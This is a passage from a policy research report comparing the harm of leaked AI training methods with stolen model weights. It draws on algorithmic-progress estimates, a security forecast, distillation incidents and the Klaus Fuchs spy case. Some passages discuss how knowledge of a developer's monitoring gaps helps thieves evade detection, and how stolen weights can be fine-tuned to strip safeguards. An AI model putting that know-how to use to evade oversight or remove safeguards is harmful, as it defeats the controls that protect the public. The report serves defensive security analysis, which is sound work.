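The most damaging details to leak are those about unfixed flaws and poorly protected copies of the weights, because a thief can use either to get around the main defences. A traffic cap on one set of servers, for example, does not protect a copy stored elsewhere. RAND similarly notes that extra copies can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

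Knowing how a developer monitors its systems, including the alarm thresholds, decoys and gaps in the logs, helps a thief stay unnoticed for longer, and the developer may leave these unchanged for months. The dates and routes of authorised transfers can matter as much for a short time. The plan by Thiergart and colleagues requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Such deliveries resemble the nuclear shipments whose schedules the IAEA wants operators to protect. Encryption limits the damage if a thief intercepts the media, as long as the keys travel separately.

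The names of people with special access are less useful on their own, because the thief still has to deceive or coerce someone. Knowledge of the general design is the least useful if the design is sound, such as knowing that the developer encrypts its weights, caps its network traffic and requires two people to approve a copy.

An ordinary researcher is unlikely to know about unfixed flaws or alarm settings, but could do serious harm by mentioning where a forgotten copy of the weights is. The developer can reduce that risk without knowing who might talk, by blocking copies that break its storage rules or by regularly searching its network for them. RAND recommends this from SL2 upwards.

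## How much is a leaked training method worth to the one who receives it?

A leaked training method is useful to any rival that can train a model, because it saves computing power, or "compute", whereas details of a developer's defences are useful only to someone planning a theft. One can value the leaked method by estimating how much compute it saves, and then how long the recipient would have needed to achieve the same saving without it. That time depends on how fast training methods improve anyway.

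### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the compute, it has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 3. Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A developer that doubles its compute and adopts a method with a gain of 3 multiplies its effective compute by six.

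The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. They started from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average prediction error, N is its number of weights and D is the amount of text it trained on. E is the error no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants researchers fit to the data. More weights or more text reduce the error, with diminishing returns.

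Ho and colleagues then added time to the equation as a variable. Each weight and each word of training text counts for a little more every year, so a 2020 model can perform like a larger model from 2015. The rates that best fit the test results show how quickly methods improved. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training words, so the rates for weights and text combine into one rate for compute.

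"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every eight months makes methods 2.83 times more efficient each year, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 6.3 and 1.8 times. The paper also compares some 90 versions of the equation used for the estimate. The ten that best predicted results left out of the fitting gave a similar central figure of 7.8 months, but a wider range of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

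The estimate covers only the long first phase of training, and it can't separate better algorithms from better data. It also implies a total gain of about 22,000 times in nine years. Ho and colleagues treated that figure with caution because they never directly observed a gain that large in their data.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since described a more awkward problem in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this could make the result too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is a particular problem for studying leaks, because developers with identical methods would have no secret methods to leak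 to each other.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates differ widely, partly because researchers are measuring different things. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

The highest estimates are for how quickly followers catch up with leading models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model's test scores fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. Followers can move faster than leaders because they know the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's answers. But the rates at individual score levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and one commenter objected that a method with such scattered results isn't reliable. Scher forecast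 a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Ho's best guess in the review is now about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate includes better data and post-training, both of which developers can keep secret. Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the older architecture that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one.

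Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and the better balance between model size and training text that the Chinchilla paper recommended. Much of what looks like a stream of new ideas may therefore be a few ideas that help more as developers add compute. However, Ho points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, and the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights.

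Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year. The largest runs in the study used 10^19 arithmetic operations, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs at more than 10^26. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, and that the main value of new recipes has been to make very large runs possible.

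If data is as important as these results suggest, a researcher who explains how the developer filters its training text could give away more than one who describes a change to the architecture. The dataset is too big to recite, but the rules for choosing it may be short enough to explain from memory. None of these studies measures this directly, because they had to use public information and could not test methods that developers still keep secret.

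### From compute saved to months gained

Suppose a secret cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of m. Without the secret, the recipient would reach the same position once ordinary progress had multiplied by m. If progress grows at a steady yearly rate g, measured in natural logarithms, it multiplies by e^(gT) in T years. Setting that equal to m gives the lead in years:

T = ln(m) / g

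A secret that cuts the compute needed to a third has m = 3, so ln(m) is about 1.10. With algorithmic progress of 2.83 times a year, g is ln(2.83), or about 1.04. The secret is then worth ln(m)/g, which is 1.06 years, or about 13 months.

Effective compute grows faster than algorithms improve, because developers also add chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithmic gains are about threefold a year and training compute grows about fivefold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also gives fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020. At 15-fold growth, g is about 2.71 and the same secret is worth only about five months.

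The secret saves the same amount of compute in both cases, but the time it saves depends on how fast the recipient could have progressed without it. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would have to wait 13 months for methods to improve threefold. A developer that can add chips as fast as the leaders would need only five months to make the same gain, because most of its progress comes from the extra chips. The 13-month figure therefore applies to a company that can't buy more chips, perhaps because of export controls, and the five-month figure applies to a well-funded rival.

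Both figures are less exact than they look. The 13 months could be anywhere from 7 to 23, based on the confidence interval from Ho and colleagues.

The choice of m matters just as much. Ho and colleagues calculated that the Chinchilla finding cut the compute needed for frontier models by a factor of 2 to 4, so m = 3 is a reasonable value for a discovery of that importance. Their estimate for the transformer is 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues found that most changes whose benefit does not grow with scale have an m below 1.5. The table gives the lead in months for each.

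| Yearly growth used for comparison | Small improvement (m = 1.5) | Major finding (m = 3) | New architecture (m = 7.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times: algorithms, from Gundlach and colleagues | 7 | 18 | 32 |
| 2.83 times: algorithms, from Ho and colleagues | 5 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 times: algorithms and data, from Epoch AI | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 times: effective compute | 2 | 5 | 9 |

When the field progresses faster, a single leaked secret saves its recipient less time, because the field would soon have made the same gain without it. Developers also produce new secrets more often, so an informant who keeps talking may be worth more than one who talks once.

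Several secrets used together usually yield less than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had tested one by one, the total gain over an LSTM was 7.9 times, while multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7 times. If training methods improve 2.83 times a year, the combined gain is equivalent to a lead of about two years, rather than about three.

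Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much larger figure in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that American developers' secrets could soon be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more compute. By the formula, that equals 10 to 20 months of growth in effective compute, or 27 to 53 months of algorithmic progress alone. But the forecast covered everything the leading developers would discover over several years, and no single researcher is likely to know all of it.

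### Why the real gain is usually smaller

The formula assumes the recipient would never otherwise learn the secret, and gives the recipient's lead on the day the method starts working. But the recipient might have learned it later by another route. If the developer publishes the method four months after the leak, the leak can't bring any of the recipient's models forward by more than four months, however much compute the method saves. The time gained is at most T or the time until the recipient would have learned the secret anyway, whichever is shorter.

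Rivals can end that shelf life at any time by discovering the method themselves, and they are more likely to do so once they can see that something works. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from 10 times more training compute. Under the formula, such a method would be worth 10 to 27 months. Yet DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, four months after o1-preview.

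The comparison somewhat understates the formula's value, because R1 did not fully match o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that 11 months after the o1 preview, open models had still not caught up with o1 on the tasks it examined. A leak well before OpenAI's release would also have been worth more, since rivals did not yet know that the approach would succeed.

Leaks used to be worth less because developers published more of their methods. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the leading developers had stopped publishing their advances, whereas almost everything had been public a couple of years earlier. With less published, each secret stays valuable for longer and rivals have more reason to look for informants.

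Staff moves, by contrast, make a leak worth less. Aschenbrenner pointed out that a Chinese developer could recruit someone who knows the secrets. If a rival is about to hire two people from a team, a leak from a passive insider on that team gives it only a short head start.

The recipient may also lack the resources or tacit knowledge to use the method. Suppose the recipient has a 40% chance of already knowing the method and, if it doesn't know it, a 50% chance of getting it to work. The average gain from a 13-month secret is then 60% of 50% of 13 months, or about four months. By the same calculation, the five-month figure falls to a month and a half. These probabilities are invented, but even fairly mild doubts greatly reduce the method's value.

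A shortage of chips also reduces m itself when a method's benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones. They estimate that at small scales, algorithms may have improved by only about 20 times in ten years, less than the 32 times they attribute to better hardware. A small company that had heard about the transformer early would have benefited, but much less than a company with a large computing cluster.

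One important exception is post-training, which is relatively cheap. Ho's review lists an estimate that individual post-training techniques typically improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could apply such techniques to public models. The other important exception is resale, since a recipient who can't use a secret may sell it to somebody who can.

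A large developer can also benefit from a leak in a way that m does not capture. Small tests can underestimate or overestimate how well a method works at scale, and finding out how it performs there takes expensive experiments. A researcher who says that a method held up in the full-sized run saves the rival that expense, even if the rival already knew about the method.

### What DeepSeek's models show

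DeepSeek is the best-known example of efficient methods making up for limited compute. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while using, according to public reports, about a tenth of the compute and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

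The saving is large compared with the effect of export controls. Aschenbrenner guessed that American chip restrictions had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers. A single secret with m = 3 would cancel that increase.

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it, so it is a poor guide to what a rival with the training method would have to spend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million and its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. The server figure is almost 300 times the cost of the run, although the servers were also used for many other jobs.

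These costs both raise and lower the value of a leak. A rival with the recipe could skip many of DeepSeek's experiments, which might save it more than the efficient final run would. But it would still need a cluster and engineers who could keep the run going, so a company with only $5.6 million and a perfect description of V3 probably could not have reproduced the model.

DeepSeek's progress also shows that followers can catch up without an informant. If methods improve several times a year, Ho finds it less mysterious that DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, especially if the company relied heavily on distillation. In one early example of distillation, a smaller model kept 97% of the original's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. To distil a model, a rival needs many of its answers, which it may be able to get as an ordinary customer. DeepSeek also published technical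 reports on V3 and R1, so other developers could read about its methods.

### How long rivals take to catch up

The delay between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long an advantage lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

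If effective compute grows 15 times a year, it doubles in roughly 93 days. A secret with m = 3 would therefore be worth more than the whole three-month gap, and could in principle let a developer that far behind catch up with the leaders. But if followers generally match the leaders' results within about three months, a secret may not stay exclusive for much longer than that, and its nominal 13 months would shrink to about three.

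Other measurements give different gaps. Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities, found an average gap of 4 months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap peaking at nearly 10 months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later narrowing to 2 to 3.5 months. The gap also depends on the test used. In an earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?* put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some open-weight models may therefore be better at well-known tests than at other work.

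Even if measured exactly, the gap would be only a rough guide to how long a secret stays valuable. A follower can match a score with more compute, distillation or a different technique without learning the leader's method, which would then still be secret and worth having. The gap is also measured from the release of the leader's model, although the leader's researchers may have known the method for many months by then. An informant could have passed it on at any point in that time.

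The gap also reflects any leaks that have already happened. Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. A lead of a few months would fit with their having failed to do so, but it would fit equally well with rivals being good at rediscovering and imitating methods.

### Stolen secrets in the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. A supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how well the leading American and Chinese developers will protect their weights and algorithmic secrets.

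Dean measures secrets by size. To count as secure against a given grade of attacker, a developer must have a 95% chance of keeping that attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte (about 170 words) of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month.

The size of a leak in kilobytes can understate its harm. The central finding of the Chinchilla paper fits in one sentence, so a developer could stay within Dean's kilobyte limit and still leak its most valuable discovery of the month.

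The forecast starts with about 1,000 employees at the leading American company who have broad access to recent secrets, rising to around 2,000 in 2026. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of them are leaking to the other side at first, as spies or under coercion, and that the share peaks at 1% in 2026. That is about five people at the start and about 20 at the peak. They would include passive insiders as well as people who copy files.

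Dean doesn't expect these leaks to let China catch up with the United States. In the forecast, China stays about six months behind the best unreleased American models until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the most advanced one. The American company then cuts the number of people with access to recent secrets to about 200, and to about 100 by the end of the year. This is possible partly because AI has taken over much of the research. Dean still thinks at least one of the 200 would probably be leaking, and doesn't expect secrets to be protected from the most capable states until 2028.

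By December 2026, parts of the forecast looked reasonable. Dean expected American companies to protect their weights at about SL3 in 2026, and one commentary from that year placed frontier developers in general at that level. Dean also expected Chinese developers to have little reason to give up open models before they reached the frontier, and the best open-weight model was still Chinese. Raschka's figure of 93 days is shorter than Dean's six months, but it compares released models, while Dean's also includes the time that American companies keep their best models to themselves.

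Dean was more doubtful that secrets could be protected. He thought American companies were unlikely to tighten office and staff security enough by the end of 2026 to stop a well-funded criminal group or a malicious insider from getting such small amounts of information out. OpenAI's restrictions on access to projects, reported three months after the forecast, tightened security somewhat, though nothing public shows that they would stop an employee from talking. The predicted theft of weights is not due until early 2027. We may never be able to check the share of employees who leak, because the count would have to include leakers who haven't been caught.

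## Is a leaked method worse than stolen weights?

Stolen weights give a thief a finished model immediately, while a leaked method provides no working model but can improve every model its recipient trains from then on. Writers on AI security disagree about which loss does more harm, partly because they have different recipients and kinds of harm in mind.

### The case for weights

The argument that weights are the greater loss has four premises:

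- The weights combine the compute, data and methods that went into a model, so whoever takes the file benefits from all three.
- Running a finished model costs very little compared with training one.
- The thief needs no research to start using the model.
- The thief can remove the model's safeguards.

RAND (2024) relied mainly on the first two in choosing to study how to protect weights. It cited estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $78 million, and that generating 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) with a model cost less than half a cent. At that rate, a thief could have generated about 12 trillion words for $78 million.

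Someone who steals a model's weights still needs enough chips to hold them. A 1-terabyte model would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group could rent that many, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands.

Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer also can't monitor what the thief does with the model, because it runs on somebody else's computers. Nevo said this weakness in safeguards became clear after the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023. Nevo considered the leak itself a minor security failure, since Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked.

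A thief who steals a model needs no research at first, but the model won't improve on its own while its developer keeps releasing stronger ones. Nevo thinks how much this matters depends on what the thief wants. It matters in economic competition between countries, though the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. If the thief wants to do something terrible with the model, the release of a better one a few months later makes no difference.

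RAND also started with weights because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data, so its choice doesn't show that losing the weights is worse.

### The case for methods

The opposite argument has three premises:

- A method carries over to later models, so its benefit can outlast any one of them.
- A method leaks more easily than a very large file.
- Researchers discover the methods for a powerful model before anyone trains it, so a developer has to protect the methods earlier.

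Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the first of these a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models better at following instructions. A rival that learned the technique before publication would not have gained a model, but could have greatly improved every language model it trained afterwards. They conclude that some insights are, in some respects, more valuable than any single model, provided the recipient has the resources to use them.

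Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4's weights without the training recipe would not help China much. He thought American developers were already working out the methods for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. On that view, the methods needed protection from foreign states years before the weights did.

Aschenbrenner made an exception for a model that can do AI research by itself. A country that stole the weights of such a model could use it to discover methods of its own, and he wrote that any American lead would then vanish. This theft worries him most, so his argument is about what to protect first and doesn't rank methods above weights permanently.

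He also predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether he was right.

How easily methods leak affects how often a developer loses them, not how much harm each loss does. It still matters a great deal with a passive insider, because a researcher who only talks can hand over a method but can only make a theft of weights more likely. In the invented example of a thief searching ten systems, a correct tip raised the chance of success by 24 percentage points, from 6% to 30%. If a leaked method were certain to work, giving the tip would be more damaging than leaking the method only if the theft did more than four times as much harm as the method. If the method had only a 30% chance of being both new to the recipient and usable, that threshold would fall to 1.25 times.

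### How far behind is the recipient?

The comparison depends on the recipient's starting point. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader and steals the leader's weights. Its best model immediately improves by six months' worth of progress. But the rival's own models keep improving, and after six months they are as good as the stolen one. The benefit shrinks steadily from six months to nothing, so it averages three months over a period of six. That is 18 "lead-months", where one lead-month is a lead of one month that lasts for one month.

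A major training method is worth about five months of progress to a well-funded rival, based on the earlier estimate that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The benefit lasts until the rival would have learned the method anyway. Multiplying the five months by that duration gives the leak's value in lead-months, which is 60 if the rival would have learned the method a year later and 15 if it would have taken three months.

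| How far behind the recipient is | Gain from stolen weights | A method is worth more if it would have stayed secret for over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 lead-months | 4 weeks |
| 6 months | 18 lead-months | 3.6 months |
| 12 months | 72 lead-months | 14 months |

The gain from stolen weights grows with the square of the gap between the stolen model and the recipient's own, because a recipient that is further behind gets a bigger improvement and keeps it for longer. A close rival gains little from a stolen model, so even a leaked method that soon loses its value is worth more to it. Stealing an unreleased model is worse than stealing a released one because the unreleased model is further ahead of what the recipient already has.

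The calculation assumes that the recipient can make full use of either the leaked method or the stolen weights, but can't improve the stolen model. It also assumes that a month's lead is equally valuable at any time, which would be wrong for a model that could automate AI research or help build a weapon.

### Why would a rival steal weights at all?

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money from stolen weights. Russia, for example, has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price if it sold access to a stolen model. Another country might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee suspects the price would be lower if free models are only a couple of months behind. A thief who offered the model openly would also risk exposure, because the developer could train its models to respond distinctively to a secret phrase, then try the phrase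 on any service it suspected.

Banerjee does not expect stolen weights to teach a rival much about how to build the next model. He thinks they are more valuable for misuse, once the thief has removed the safeguards, and for faster research, if the developer uses the stolen model internally and has not released it. He imagines a lagging country stealing a model that speeds up AI research fivefold and using it for its own research.

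The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also treats internal models, including those that produce training data for other models, as China's main target. Banerjee's doubts therefore apply mostly to released models and commercial thieves.

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett expects protecting weights to become less important over time. He compares it to earlier attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography, and the copying of music and films. The comparison fits a model that many people already have copies of better than it fits a frontier model. Anyone who bought a record could copy it, but a developer can keep its weights on its own servers while customers use the model.

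### Is secrecy worth the cost?

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, grants that heavy security has real drawbacks. He points out that when a company divides up information, fewer people can help with each research problem. Researchers who find the rules too annoying may leave for a competitor, and people who change jobs take secrets with them anyway.

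Brundage concludes that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would probably cost too much, although some are worth protecting for a time. He considers many leaks tolerable because a secret is valuable only to someone with the computing hardware to use it, and only because it leads to better weights or better use of them. He would rather focus on protecting the weights of the most capable models, which hardly anyone needs to access directly.

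This argument is mainly about where to put effort. A developer could believe that a leaked method would do more harm than stolen weights and still protect the weights first, because it is more likely to succeed in protecting them.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the secrets can be protected. He estimates that only dozens of people at a developer need the key details of any one breakthrough, and he has heard from several people that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. He answers the objection that security slows research by arguing that the United States would do better to progress at 90% of full speed and keep the results than to go at full speed and have rivals take everything.

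Much of this dispute depends on how much security slows a developer down. Losing 10% of a year's progress sets a developer back about five weeks, much less than the five months a rival might gain from a major secret. Brundage gives 50% as an example of a slowdown that no company could accept. At that rate, the developer would lose six months of progress every year, which would narrow its lead by more than the leak of one such secret. Aschenbrenner also assumes in his reply that the security works. If secrets still got out, the developer would suffer both the delay and the leak.

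### Distillation

A rival can copy much of what a model does without an insider's help, by training its own model on that model's answers (distillation).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges.

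*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the total at 44.8 million or more exchanges after later disclosures. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, involved over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make.

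In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "systematic" distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation the same month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, rejected Anthropic's charges in an interview with the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, he calls distillation a common industry technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, and developers routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic objects to the false accounts and broken terms of service.

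People also disagree about how much distillation helps. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said distilled copies are not as capable as the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers distillation a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main reason for Chinese developers' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and hurt independent developers more than large technology companies.

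The counts of exchanges measure how much data a company collected, not how much its models improved, so they can't settle this. SCSP acknowledges that test scores alone aren't enough to tell a Chinese developer's own progress from what it gained through distillation.

Stealing a released model's weights does less damage than it otherwise would, because rivals can already get part of the benefit through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers they get as customers. Distillation reduces the value of a leaked method by less, because a model's answers seldom reveal how the developer filtered its data or which experiments failed. Rivals also can't distill a model that the developer hasn't released to anyone.

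Even for released models, Brundage expects distillation will sometimes fall short and an attacker will still want the weights. One reason may be that customers usually see only the text a model produces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that in the original form of distillation, from 2015, the weaker model learns to match the probabilities the stronger one gives to every possible output. Anyone who holds the weights can compute all those probabilities.

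### What happens when a recipient gets both?

Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the architecture but little else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case the thief could ask the model about those documents. Coding assistants trained on a developer's whole codebase, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about, would carry this risk.

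A leaked method can make stolen weights more useful. A thief who knows the developer's latest post-training technique can apply it to the stolen model without paying for pretraining, and a leaked inference technique would make the model cheaper to run. Even a small group could then use methods that would otherwise require it to build a frontier model first.

The gains from stolen weights and a leaked method overlap at first, because a stolen model already includes the benefit of the methods used to train it. Later they reinforce each other. If a thief has only the weights, the model falls behind, but a thief who also has the method can keep improving it and train a successor. That thief can also use the stolen model to write training data for the successor, or to check whether the method a researcher described gives similar results.

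Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also taken many algorithmic secrets. If so, theft of weights alone may be rare. A leak of methods alone is much easier to imagine, since one conversation with a passive insider would be enough.

### Three kinds of harm

A leaked method usually does a developer more commercial harm than stolen weights, because a rival can build it into its own products without leaving proof of where it came from. The rival can then take the developer's customers or force it to cut prices. The developer's loss does not necessarily harm the public, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the spread of general improvements in AI usually damages the company that made them, but that people disagree about whether it is good or bad for society.

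A leak can also shift power between states. Whether leaked methods or stolen weights matter more then depends on how far behind the recipient is and on what the model can do. While models only assist researchers, a state that can train its own models gains more from methods. Once a model can do most of the research itself, losing its weights is worse.

Stolen weights are clearly worse than a leaked method for misuse, such as attacks on computer networks or help with a biological weapon. The attacker needs one capable model without safeguards, not a better way to train the next one. Post-training and inference methods are a partial exception, since small teams could use them on public models.

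### Four recipients compared

Nobody has published a measurement of how much a particular leak or theft sped up its recipient, or how much misuse followed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to estimate the impact of particular thefts and leave developers to decide which insights are sensitive. The rankings below are therefore judgements based on the arguments above.

| Recipient | More harmful loss | How soon | For how long |
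|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group with few chips | Weights | Days or weeks | As long as the model is good enough to do damage |
| Commercial rival close to the frontier | Method | Months, with its next model | Until the rival would have learned the method anyway |
| State with large data centres | Method, unless the model can automate AI research | Months for a method, weeks for weights | Possibly several generations of models |
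| State short of chips | Weights | Weeks, or months if it distils a smaller model | Until its own models catch up, perhaps a year or more |

Criminals can already get help from frontier models without stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion group that stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, from several companies. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. But Anthropic disrupted the operations it found, and none of the cyberattacks in the report used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stolen weights could give such a group a stronger model that nobody could switch off, while a training method would be of little use to it except to sell.

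A leaked method is worse than stolen weights if it goes to a commercial rival near the frontier. Such a rival already has a good model and would find it hard to sell a stolen one without exposure, but it can use a leaked method the next time it trains a model. The harm from the leaked method may last only a few months if other developers are close to the same discovery. Stolen weights would be worse if they went to a rival far behind the frontier that was willing to use them in secret, for example to produce training data.

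A state with large data centres can test a leaked method at full scale and, if it has enough chips, run millions of copies of a stolen model. For now, the leaked method is the worse loss, because such a state can already train strong models and a better method would improve all of them. The exception for automated research is especially important here, since a state with many chips could run a huge number of copies of a stolen model that can do AI research.

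The last case is the least certain. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, observes that organisations with a lot of compute developed many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models. A state short of chips is therefore less likely to discover such methods on its own, which makes a leak more valuable to it. But methods whose benefit grows with scale would help it least, and it would still have to pay for training.

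A state that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The Cipher Brief warns that China could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones and so get around American chip controls. A shortage of chips would still limit what a state could do with stolen models because, as Brundage points out, most computing hardware goes to running models, not training them. The state might have enough chips for its intelligence services and weapons laboratories long before it could offer the model to a whole economy.

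## What do past cases and expert judgement show about scientists who leak?

The best-documented leaks by scientists come from the project that built the first atomic bombs. Historians can now compare what the spies passed on with how Soviet physicists used it, but nobody can yet do this for leaks from an AI developer. There has been at least one major criminal trial in AI, but it concerned copied documents. Experts have given their judgement on other kinds of leak, but they also have few cases to draw on.

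### What Klaus Fuchs passed on

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who became a British citizen in 1942 and worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first nuclear weapons. According to a file cited in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, he made his first handover to a Soviet agent in September 1941. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bombs.

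The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* reproduces part of the statement Fuchs signed on 27 January 1950. He originally meant only to tell the Soviet authorities that work on a bomb was under way. When they asked for details, he agreed, at first giving them mainly the results of his own work. At Los Alamos he also explained the principle behind the plutonium bomb's design, which he considered the worst thing he had done. Later, at the British research centre at Harwell, he grew uneasy and began to hold some things back. He last handed over information in February or March 1949.

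Fuchs only supplied information, so he comes close to what the IAEA calls a passive insider. But he probably handed over papers, as an active insider might, rather than only talking. His Soviet contact in Britain, Ursula Beurton, recalled that they never spent more than half an hour together and that two minutes would have been enough. Two minutes is too short to explain bomb physics. Still, much of what he passed on was his own work, which he could have explained aloud to anyone able to follow it.

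### What the Soviet Union gained

Fuchs told Soviet physicists that some plutonium atoms split without any trigger, which can set a bomb off too early and spoil the explosion. This problem was entirely new to them because they had no plutonium to test, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Fuchs also gave them a fairly detailed description of the American bomb, and they copied its design for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that they copied it because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

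The Soviet Union had the American bomb design but still had to obtain the material for a bomb. In August 1945 it did not know where it would get its uranium, and it later had to shut its first plutonium reactor for a year because of technical problems. By 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people, about half of them mining or searching for uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, had first promised a bomb for 1947, but it took until 1949.

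Distrust and secrecy also made the intelligence less useful. In October 1941 another agent sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet Union was fighting for its survival, and the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, so nobody acted on it. Kurchatov first saw the report about a year later.

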